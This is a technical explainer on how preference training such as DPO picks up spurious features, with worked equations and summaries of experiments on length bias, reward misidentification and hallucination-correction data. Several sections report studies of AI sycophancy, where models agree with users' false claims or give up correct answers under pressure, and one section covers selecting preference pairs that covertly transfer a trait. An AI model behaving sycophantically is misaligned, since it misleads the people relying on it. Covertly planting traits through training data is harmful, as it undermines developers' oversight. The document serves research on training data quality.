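|---|---|---|---|---|
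| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.533 | −0.267 |

Moya and colleagues distinguish two ways a spurious feature gains weight. Mean bias comes from $\mu_s$. Preferred responses are longer on average, so length gains weight even when it doesn't vary with accuracy, as in the top row. Correlation leakage comes from the cross term. It acts alone in the bottom row, where preferred responses aren't longer on average than rejected ones but the model still gives length some weight.

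More accurate responses tend to be longer and tend to win, so we would expect winners to be longer. If they aren't, then the shorter responses must be winning among equally accurate ones, and the model learns to prefer shorter responses. The weight on length measures whether length helps to predict the label once accuracy is known.

That also explains the third row. With $\mu_i=0.4$ and a cross term of 0.5, accuracy alone accounts for an average length difference of 0.2. The observed difference is also 0.2, so length adds no information and gets no weight.

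Moya and colleagues' main theorem has an exception for such cases. Under the theorem, if either $\mu_s$ or the cross term differs from zero, then "generically" the spurious weight does too. They define the word as "outside a set of measure zero", so if you drew the entries of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact cancellation would be zero. An average length difference of 0.21 instead of 0.2 gives length a weight of 0.013. But in a real dataset, these entries aren't independent random draws, because the same labelers' choices determine both $\mu_i$ and $\mu_s$.

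### When the two routes cancel

Suppose labelers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward $w\cdot f_i$ that depends only on intended features, and the model can observe all of these features. Take two responses before anyone has compared them, and let $\delta$ be the features of $y_1$ minus those of $y_2$. A labeler prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(w\cdot\delta_i)$. In that case $d=\delta$, and otherwise $d=-\delta$, so the average of $d$ for these two responses is

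$$\big(2\sigma(w\cdot\delta_i)-1\big)\,\delta\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,(w\cdot\delta_i)\,\delta.$$

Averaging over all pairs gives $\mu_i=\tfrac12\Sigma_{ii}w$ and $\mu_s=\tfrac12\Sigma_{si}w$. (The label can flip the sign of $d$, but this leaves the products in $\Sigma$ unchanged.) Substituting $\theta_i=w/\beta$ and $\theta_s=0$ into the equilibrium equations makes both sides of the first equal to $\Sigma_{ii}w/\beta$ and both sides of the second equal to $\Sigma_{si}w/\beta$, so the spurious weight is zero however strongly length and accuracy vary together.

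This result doesn't depend on the approximation. With these weights, the model predicts the labelers' exact probability for every pair, and no other prediction has a lower average loss. These are the only weights that make those predictions if no feature is a fixed combination of the others.

The exception therefore includes labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in preference learning, and judge only what they should. Moya and colleagues correctly point out that their theory doesn't require Bradley–Terry labelers, but their theorem gives no reason to expect spurious weight with these labelers.

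Moya and colleagues ran a test with such labelers, using five intended features, five correlated spurious ones and 10,000 pairs. The spurious weights rose and then drifted down, but ended above the predicted value. They conclude that the linear approximation no longer described the later stages of training.

The slope formula predicts this rise, because the pull from $\Sigma$ sets in only once the weights have grown. In the third row of the table, small steps down the slope raise the weight on length to 0.077, at which point the weight on accuracy is 0.246. The weight on length then returns to zero. A training run that stops early would keep some of the weight on length. Preference training is often short; for example, the DPO stage of OLMo 3 passes through the data once.

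### What breaks the cancellation

Models rarely measure intended features perfectly. Suppose the model measures accuracy with an independent error whose mean square equals that of accuracy. The averages and the cross term stay the same, but $\Sigma_{ii}$ doubles. In the third row, the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.114 and the weight on accuracy falls from 0.4 to 0.171. If the model can't measure accuracy at all, length gets a weight of 0.2. The labelers ignore length throughout, and the model uses it only as a substitute for the part of accuracy it can't measure.

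Length can also sway the labelers. If their reward puts weight on length as well as accuracy, the same derivation shows that the model learns both weights unchanged. The second row, with weights of 0.333 and 0.133, fits labelers who count length 0.4 times as much as accuracy. It fits equally well if labelers ignore length and a third of the mean square of the observed accuracy is error. Both explanations produce the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so a developer can't use these statistics to determine which is right. The developer can distinguish them by showing labelers a response and a longer version that says the same thing.

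Random labelling errors are less of a problem. In this approximation they shrink $\mu_i$ and $\mu_s$ in the same proportion, which preserves the cancellation.

When two features always occur together, the data cannot separate their effects. Moya and colleagues constructed a case in which one intended feature and the spurious feature occurred together in every pair. The labels depended only on intended features, but the spurious feature's weight didn't disappear as the number of pairs grew. Such pairs determine only the sum of the two weights. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally, so the spurious feature gets half the weight that the intended one should have.

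Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar problem in simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 pairs of movements, labelled using a known true reward. One robot had to feed a person with a spoon. In most training movements the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth predicted the label about as well as the true distance did. The reward model learned the signed distance, under which a spoon behind the head scores higher than one at the mouth.

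The reward model still ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, because they came from the same kind of movements as the training pairs. A robot trained on its scores fed the person successfully in 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the figures were 1.3% and 97.0%. Tien and colleagues also found that irrelevant features, hidden causal features and noisy preferences can each make the problem worse. The effect of noise goes beyond what the linear analysis predicts, but their reward models were neural networks, which can fit noise in a finite dataset.

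### When the correlation changes

Weight on a spurious feature does no harm while the correlation lasts. In the second row of the table, the preferred response leads by an average of $\beta\,\theta\cdot\mu=2(0.333\times0.4+0.133\times0.3)=0.35$. If length stops correlating with quality after training, the lead falls to 0.27, and if the correlation reverses, it falls to 0.19. Even when the average length difference is zero, individual responses still differ in length, so the learned weight on length causes errors.

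Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall under new conditions into two parts. The estimation error comes from having a limited number of pairs. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many pairs halve it. The shift error is what would remain with unlimited pairs from the same source. It depends on the equilibrium weights, and collecting more data makes the estimate of those weights more precise but doesn't change the weights themselves.

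An experiment with small neural networks shows that reliance on a shortcut can persist even with much more training data. The labels depended on a hidden quality. The network received intended features that measured this quality with a lot of noise, and a shortcut feature that measured it with little. When the researchers reversed the correlation between the shortcut feature and quality, accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

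They also tested a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on choosing the better of two hotels for a traveller. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice. The descriptions also included details that the formula ignored, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby. In the 5,000 training pairs, these details correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with quality. After ordinary DPO, without the ties that the paper proposes as a remedy, the model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation. Accuracy fell to 74% when the correlation vanished and to 64% when it reversed.

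A model that relied only on the spurious details would have got nearly every reversed pair wrong, so this model had learned something about both kinds of feature. The formula set the labels, so labelers' tastes can't explain the result. More likely, combining price, distance and amenities is hard for a small model, while a single spurious detail is almost enough to predict the label. Some of the drop may also come from training before DPO. The spurious details included the year of renovation and whether the hotel belonged to a premium chain, and the model may already have associated these with good hotels.

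### How optimisation amplifies a biased reward

The loss for a reward model has the same form as the DPO loss, so the equilibrium analysis applies to reward models too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives how the reinforcement learning that follows changes the frequency of a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. Starting from the exact solution in which each response's probability grows by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, its result amounts to

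$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{does not agree}\big]}.$$

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement one extra point. With $\beta=1$, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, which lets it move further from the reference model, it agrees 65% of the time. Optimisation can only amplify agreement that already occurs, because if the reference model never agreed, the odds would stay at zero.

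Training can make agreement more common even when it earns a lower average reward than correction, because the exponential favours rare high scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing responses score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. Training then makes agreement more common under a weak penalty ($\beta=1$) but rarer under a strong one ($\beta=10$). A developer who compares only the average rewards would miss this effect.

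### Comparing training methods

According to the theory, a stronger correlation should produce more spurious behaviour. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the pairs had a spurious pattern, such as a date in only the preferred answer.

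They compared DPO with two other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the preferred responses and ignores the rejected ones. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses both, but treats each response separately as desirable or undesirable. The table gives percentage accuracy on broader test sets, averaged over the three models, with 10% and then 90% spurious pairs.

| Task and spurious pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
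|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: preferred solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document: preferred answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions about a document: preferred answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
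| Questions about a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a document: the preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task. DPO and KTO did better in maths, and supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about documents. More spurious pairs sometimes made no difference, and in one maths task supervised fine-tuning scored ten points higher when there were more of them. In two of the three instruction-following tasks, most models' accuracies were too close to zero to compare.

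DPO may look the most robust in the table only because it changed the models very little, so they learned little from the flaws in the preference pairs. Its accuracy on questions about documents stayed between 28.4% and 31.1% across eight quite different datasets, and in maths between 77.5% and 78.7% across four. The training settings also suggest this, since DPO made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three with a learning rate nearly seven times as high.

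Accuracy is also an indirect measure of spurious behaviour. A model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly, so these scores wouldn't show the habit.

### A trait that the pairs do not display

The pairs in these experiments contain the spurious feature for anyone to see. The delta-learning pairs in the OLMo 3 data showed no sycophancy, yet they made the models that Blank and colleagues trained more sycophantic. A short calculation helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose one model writes every preferred response, with probabilities $p_C$, and another writes every rejected one, with probabilities $p_R$. For two responses in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred one:

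$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log(p_C/p_R)$. DPO therefore rewards whatever the writer of the preferred responses does more often than the writer of the rejected ones, whether or not it makes a response better. The cancellation does not prevent this, because the "labeler" here is the identity of the writer.

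The formula covers only the prompts in the data, which include almost no arguments about facts. To test whether sycophancy still follows the same rule, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the models' rates.

The difference between the writers' sycophancy rates doesn't always predict how sycophantic the student becomes. Qwen3-4B is slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B (6.7% and 5.3%), but training with the 4B model's responses as the preferred ones lowered the student's rate from 12.5% to 6.6%. Among the Llama models, a pair of writers with almost equal rates produced a more sycophantic student than a pair in which one rate was 1.7 times the other. Some other difference between the writers, perhaps in general ability, must also affect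 the result.

Tülu 3, another open model, provides a cleaner comparison. Its original DPO stage used responses from many models and a GPT judge, and lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B write all the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, the sycophancy rate was 27.0%.

Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score agreement with the user in every pair of the OLMo 3 data, without showing it which response was preferred. It found agreement in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. This is evidence against the plausible alternative explanation that preferred responses agree with users slightly more often, by a margin too small for a reader to notice. When only one response endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A developer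 who measured $\mu_s$ for visible agreement would have predicted that training makes the model slightly less sycophantic.

The contrast between the two writers matters more than the preferred responses alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that use both responses, including KTO, raised it at least as much as DPO did. For two of the six, though, more than a quarter of the replies contained no readable answer, so their exact figures are unreliable.

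The rate of sycophancy rose with the number of randomly chosen delta-learning pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated sycophancy but also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 56% to 39%.

These rates come from objections that don't suggest another answer, such as "Are you sure?" When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. DPO may therefore have made the model more likely to abandon an answer under pressure, but not more likely to adopt the user's view.

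*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports hidden transfer of a trait through preference pairs selected for that purpose, using a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. A model scores ordinary preference pairs with and without an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic". The method then selects the pairs in which the instruction most increases the model's preference for the response already marked as better, leaving the labels unchanged. DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait more than DPO on random pairs did, and the effect carried over to models other than the scoring model.

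When Blank and colleagues applied this method to the delta-learning pairs, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a model at most three percentage points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. The selection did work on Tulu 2.5, an older dataset with a different mix of writers. They attribute the small difference on the delta-learning pairs to delta learning spreading the signal across the whole dataset, so that a random sample carries almost as much of it as a selected one.

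## Pairs made by human correction of single segments

The hidden transfer of sycophancy came from a contrast between two writers. Developers can remove most of this contrast by deriving both responses from the same text. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues gave labelers a model's description of an image and asked them to correct only the false segments. The original became the rejected response and the corrected version the preferred one.

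### Correcting the false segments

Suppose a labeler gets the clock-tower description that ends "The clock seems to show 3:55" and changes only the time, to 11:20. The table compares the new pair with the earlier pair of separate descriptions.

| Difference | Two separate descriptions | A description and its correction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the clock | 11:20 against 3:55 | 11:20 against 3:55 |
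| Length | 37 words against 21 | 21 words each |
| Tone | Certain against hedged | Both hedged |
| Choice of words | "busy" against "crowded", and others | Same |
| Sentence structure | Different | Same |

Only the time still differs, which is the part of the difference that Yu and colleagues call truly preferred behaviour.

A correction can also supply a fact that a ranking can't. Yu and colleagues' own example is a photograph of another clock tower, whose clock shows 15:26. One response gave the time as 11:50 and another as 11:20, and the labelers corrected both to 15:26. They also corrected one response's description of the flags from orange and pink to red, green, yellow and blue.

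The dataset has about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing collection of instructions and some written by GPT-4. Muffin, an open model that accepts images, wrote the responses. The annotated responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes such as colour for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and other errors for 6.8%.

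### How much the corrections helped

Yu and colleagues trained Muffin on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives the corrected segments extra weight. They also trained it on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images, with answers written by people. People then marked the hallucinations in each model's responses to 146 prompts. The table gives the percentage of responses with each type of error.

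| Error | Muffin | Muffin with VQAv2 only | RLHF-V | LLaVA-RLHF | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 37.7 | 22.6 |
| Positions | 16.4 | 17.1 | 7.5 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Numbers | 26.0 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Any type | 74.7 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 45.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that RLHF-V reduced the hallucination rate by 34.8%, which is the relative fall for objects, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The relative fall for errors of any type was 25.7%. Of Muffin's 146 responses, 109 had some hallucination, compared with 95 after training on VQAv2 and 81 after further training on the corrections, so half of the fall came from VQAv2. The corrections seem to account for the whole improvement on objects and positions, while VQAv2 explains most of the improvement on numbers.

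With only 146 prompts, the drop from 95 responses to 81 is less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets as independent samples. The result for objects is firmer. A separate benchmark supports it, with the share of responses containing a hallucinated object falling from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V.

LLaVA-RLHF, a model from the same period, was trained on about 10,000 human comparisons of whole responses. It hallucinated in 72.6% of responses on the 146 prompts, despite having seven times as many labels as RLHF-V. But it started from a different model, so Yu and colleagues ran a more closely matched test, replacing their own data with the 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF comparisons that concern hallucination. Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as training on roughly ten times as many comparisons. The prompts and the model that wrote the responses still differed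 between the datasets, so this test can't isolate the effect of correcting segments.

A correction also takes longer than a choice. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed three annotators on 21 image descriptions. Editing one response by hand took a median of 681 seconds, compared with 336 seconds for ranking four. The means were much closer, at 711 and 684 seconds, because some rankings took very long. If correction required a tenth as many labels, it would still save time overall even if each label took twice as long.

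The corrections helped a model less when it hadn't written the responses being corrected. On the same type of data, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by 5.9% in relative terms, while Muffin's fell by about 15% beyond the effect of VQAv2. This is plausibly because the pairs address Muffin's mistakes, some of which LLaVA rarely makes.

Yu and colleagues also tested for correlations that models learn from images, such as the one between streets and people. They measured how much more often a model hallucinates common objects in scenes where those objects usually appear. The increase, averaged over four kinds of scene, was 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. However, RLHF-V's baseline rate was already low. In street scenes its rate doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about a third, from 20.6% to 28.0%. RLHF-V made fewer errors of this kind,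 but the figures don't show that it relied less on the scene.

### Chains of small rewrites

Researchers have also applied the idea to text without images. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), labelers marked false and irrelevant spans in answers, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) had people or language models make minimal edits to the less preferred response and assumed that every edit improved it.

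CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, divided the work differently: people find the faults and the model repairs them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first answered difficult questions about reviews, news articles, encyclopedia pages and research papers. The procedure then had four steps:

1. A labeler highlights spans that they like or dislike and ticks reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy".
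2. Llama receives the answer, the feedback and the source document, and rewrites one disliked span at a time from left to right.
3. A check on the edit distance between versions rejects chains that change several places in one step, and Llama tries again.
4. Each version becomes the preferred response in a pair with the version just before it.

On average, labelers marked 4.7 spans per answer as disliked and 0.5 as liked. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 steps, each a pair. Marking the spans added little work because labelers already had to read both answers closely to choose between them. The full procedure took 455 seconds for two answers, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone (A/B ranking).

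CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on different types of pairs from this project and compared the resulting models. For each type, they used the loss that worked best on validation data. They report Elo ratings, in which a larger gap between two models means the higher-rated one should win more often. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts, and an automated judge made 2,898 on 138 prompts.

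| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from people | Elo from automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two ranked answers (A/B) | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and its first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of single steps | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

In the human ratings, single steps led A/B ranking by 169 points, which on the usual Elo scale implies an expected win rate of about 73%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, but the automated judge also found a clear lead. The lead over full rewrites was only 22 points, or an expected win rate of about 53%, and wasn't statistically significant.

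The advantage over A/B ranking could come from the improvements that people asked for rather than from removing spurious differences. The preferred answers contain these improvements, while both answers in an A/B pair may lack them. Full rewrites did nearly as well as single steps, even though they change several things at once.

A narrow difference is not sufficient either. The first edits were as narrow and as numerous as the sampled single steps, yet they scored 95 points lower with people and 167 points lower with the automated judge. First edits always repair the earliest disliked span, so they probably cover fewer kinds of fault. CH-Wang and colleagues also warn that a half-finished chain may be inconsistent in style or aims, so a single step doesn't always improve the answer.

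### The editor's own habits

In an RLHF-V pair, a model wrote the false segment and a person wrote its replacement, so any habit in how the editors write correlates with the preferred label. For example, both corrections in Yu and colleagues' clock tower example give the time in 24-hour form. If the editors always used this form and the model used it less often, a model trained on these pairs could learn the format along with the correct time. An editor who knows the correct time might also change "seems to show" to "shows", and the two responses would again differ in tone.

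Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give a formal account of how edits express preferences. They study people who edit an assistant's drafts for their own use. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user edits $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi_*$ be the model that best balances few edits against staying close to the reference model. They assume that

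$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_*(y\mid x)}.$$

A pair of these two texts can arise in two ways: the reference model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the reverse. The odds that $y'$ is the edited version are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y'\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_*(y'\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

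This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log(\pi_*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has the same form as the reward in DPO. Under the assumption, every consistent habit counts as a preference. If users change "crowded" to "busy" four times as often as they make the opposite change, the best model must assign four times as much probability to the version with "busy". That is reasonable for a user who wants drafts in their own style, but the same habit is a spurious feature when it comes from a labeler hired to correct facts.

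CH-Wang and colleagues largely avoid the editor's wording by having Llama write both versions. But they also instruct Llama to fix any formatting errors at each step, which can correlate tidy formatting with the preferred label. Llama may also change the text around a disliked span for coherence.

Human wording can also make a response hard for the model to learn from. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty. In *onPanda*, hand-edited responses had a perplexity of 1.596, compared with 1.171 for responses the model had written alone. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so this 36% increase means the average surprise was about three times as high. When annotators instead corrected the first wrong token and let the model continue from there, perplexity rose by less than 1%.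 Yang, Liu and colleagues didn't test which responses are better for training.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can hardly learn a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write. A small update can multiply a tiny probability many times. The DPO reward then becomes large and the pair loses its influence on training, although the model is still very unlikely to produce the response. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) makes the same argument.

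To test a remedy, Yang, Luo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B to imitate reference answers and corrections by GPT-4V, then applied DPO. On AMBER, an image-description benchmark, 12.8% of responses contained hallucinations, compared with 27.5% without the imitation step. The rate was 21.4% with imitation alone, so imitation helped on its own as well as preparing the model for DPO. The problem should be milder for RLHF-V, where people changed an average of 2.65 segments and left the rest in the model's words.

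### Errors that stay in both responses

Labelers often don't find the same faults. In *onPanda*, four people independently corrected the same response to each of 21 prompts. Any two of them placed their first correction at the same token 31% of the time, and within four tokens of each other 44% of the time. This agreement is far above chance, but a corrected response still depends considerably on who corrected it. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement on exact spans, although they point out that a labeler who left a span unmarked might still have agreed with another labeler's criticism of it.

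An error that a labeler misses appears in both responses, so training on the pair does not teach the model to avoid it. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive answers, so confidently stated falsehoods may be the most likely to remain after correction.

### Deletions and omissions

When a description mentions people who aren't in the picture, a labeler can delete the sentence or replace it with a true one. Deleting it makes the preferred response shorter, while replacing it can keep the length but change the subject. In Yu and colleagues' example, the original mentions people scattered around the scene, and the corrected version mentions trees behind the buildings instead. This pair may teach the model to mention trees as well as to avoid inventing people.

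If labelers often delete false statements, a model can reduce its hallucinations by saying less. A comparison by Yang, Luo and colleagues suggests this may happen. On AMBER, a model trained with RLHF-V's data mentioned 46.1% of the objects in the images, while LLaVA-1.5-13B mentioned 51.9%. The RLHF-V model hallucinated in fewer of its responses (25.1% against 31.8%), but the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image was only slightly lower (6.3% against 6.8%). Fewer mentions could explain much of the difference in the response-level rates. The RLHF-V figures come from another paper, though, so the test conditions may have differed.

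Yu and colleagues' own results don't show a general loss of detail. GPT-4's score for how informative the responses were rose from 33.4 for Muffin to 40.0 for RLHF-V, although a separate score for detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3. On their object benchmark, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 24.5% to 7.5%, so the model became more accurate there, whether or not it also said less.

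CH-Wang and colleagues asked Llama to keep each edit about as long as the original unless the feedback required a different length. Some passages still changed length. In one answer about a restaurant review, a labeler's feedback led Llama to expand a short remark about nacho toppings into a longer explanation of why toppings matter.

Omissions are harder to correct because there is no false segment to replace. If a description of the tower leaves out the clock, every statement in it can still be true. Wu and colleagues therefore had labelers mark missing information for the answer as a whole, along with the source sentences that contained it. Labelers for CH-Wang and colleagues could flag a span for lacking useful detail, but only if the answer already had a passage where the detail belonged. Adding the missing fact would fix that answer but also make the preferred response longer, and over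 many such pairs length would again correlate with the preferred label.

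## Pairs made by replacing segments with the model's own alternatives

Pairs made by people correcting a model's descriptions address that model's mistakes, and another model may make different ones. Yu and colleagues checked this in RLAIF-V for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they wanted to train. The public version of the RLHF-V dataset contains responses from five models, mostly Muffin (38.7%) and LLaVA 1.0 (28.8%), but none from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across eight types of question about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores for avoiding hallucinations correlated at −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with LLaVA 1.0's. Eight scores per model are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign in them that the models score poorly on the same types of question.

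Paying people to correct the responses of every new model would be expensive. RLAIF-V and a later method that extends it instead take both responses in each pair from the model being trained, and use a model to label them. Developers can then make new pairs for each new model, and the pairs contain that model's own mistakes.

### Ranking whole responses

RLAIF-V samples several responses to each prompt from the model in training, under identical conditions. A small language model splits each response into factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns the claims into yes-or-no questions. The labeler answers each question from the image and rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". Any two responses with different numbers of rejected claims can form a pair, and the one with fewer is preferred. The developers keep at most two randomly chosen pairs per prompt, then apply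 the length filter, which brings the average difference in length below one word.

Grading a long description is hard because it mixes many true and false statements. Answering a question about a single claim is much easier, so an openly available model can act as the labeler.

Yu and colleagues count the rejected claims instead of calculating their share of all claims, and people agreed more often with the resulting pairs. One reason may be that a model can lower the share by padding. Adding five safe claims to a response with one error lowers the share of errors but not their number. Counting favours short responses instead, so the length filter is needed. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the filter removes the mean bias in length but not necessarily the correlation leakage.

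The developers then train the model on the pairs with DPO. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, so they collect new responses from the trained model and repeat the procedure. Yu and colleagues did this four times, with 4,000 prompts each time.

The clock tower shows what ranking whole responses can and can't do. Suppose the photograph, in which the clock shows 11:20, also includes a blue van in front of the tower. A model describes the scene three times, and the labeler rejects every false claim and no true one. (The responses and scores in this example are invented.)

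| Response | Tower | Time on the clock | Van | Rejected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stone | 3:55 (rejected) | Blue | 1 |
| B | Stone | 11:20 | Red (rejected) | 1 |
| C | Brick (rejected) | 11:20 | Red (rejected) | 2 |

A and B have the same number of errors, so they don't form a pair. A beats C, although A gives the wrong time (3:55) and C gives the right one (11:20). DPO on this pair makes 3:55 more likely and 11:20 less likely, even though the labeler judged each time correctly.

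Over many pairs, true claims should appear in the preferred response more often than false ones, so mistakes like this partly average out. They still slow learning, because the two responses can differ in several facts and the label records only which response was preferred overall.

### Replacing segments topic by topic

In *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare statements from a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text, one topic at a time. They assemble one response from the model's best statements on each topic and another from its worst. They first called the method topic-level preference overwriting. In the revised version, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, they renamed it topic-level preference rewriting and added a curriculum, which orders examples from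 easy to hard.

Combining statements from different responses makes it much easier to get a fully correct response. Suppose a description covers six topics and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A whole description is then correct with probability $0.6^6$, or about 5%, and the chance that at least one of ten descriptions is fully correct is 38%. But the chance that the ten descriptions contain at least one correct statement on every topic is over 99.9%, although the labeler still has to recognise which statements are correct.

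The model begins by writing ten descriptions of the image. One of them, chosen at random, becomes the template for both responses in the pair. In the clock-tower example, let it be response A:

> A stone clock tower stands in a busy square. Its clock shows 3:55, and a blue van is parked in front.

A language model splits all ten descriptions into self-contained facts. The template contains four: the tower is made of stone, the square is busy, the clock shows 3:55, and there is a blue van in front of the tower. The 2024 version used Llama 3 for this and the other text-only steps, while the 2025 version uses the reference model. As in RLAIF-V, the instructions exclude opinions. If the template had called the tower the heart of the scene, that remark would ideally stay in both finished responses, so it could not become associated with the preferred label.

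Ten descriptions may mention the clock only a few times. To get more alternatives, the language model turns each fact into a wh-question, so "The clock shows 3:55" becomes "What time does the clock show?" The reference model uses the image to answer the question, and its answers might include 11:20, 11:25 and 6:00. He and colleagues report that such answers tend to be more accurate than statements in a long description, which makes sense because the model has only one thing to get right.

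The procedure then has to work out which statements are alternatives to each other. Two statements count as being on the same topic only if they pass two tests:

- A language model judges that the two sentences describe the same topic.
- Features from the part of the model that processes images indicate that the sentences refer to similar regions. The 2024 version uses a threshold of 0.9 for this visual correlation.

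An algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups the linked statements into clusters. If a shop window in the square contains another clock, which shows 11:35, the visual test should keep "The clock shows 11:20" and "The clock shows 11:35" apart because they refer to different parts of the photograph, even though they look like rival statements about one clock.

Next, the labeler scores every statement $u$ in a cluster. It answers a yes-or-no question about the statement, as in RLAIF-V, but the score also reflects how confident the answer is:

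$$S(u)=p_{\text{yes}}-p_{\text{no}}.$$

If the labeler answers "Is the time on the clock 11:20?" with a 90% probability of "yes" and a 6% probability of "no", the score is 0.84. The other 4% goes to other words. The extremes for the four topics might be as follows:

| Topic | Highest-scoring alternative | Lowest-scoring alternative |
|---|---|---|
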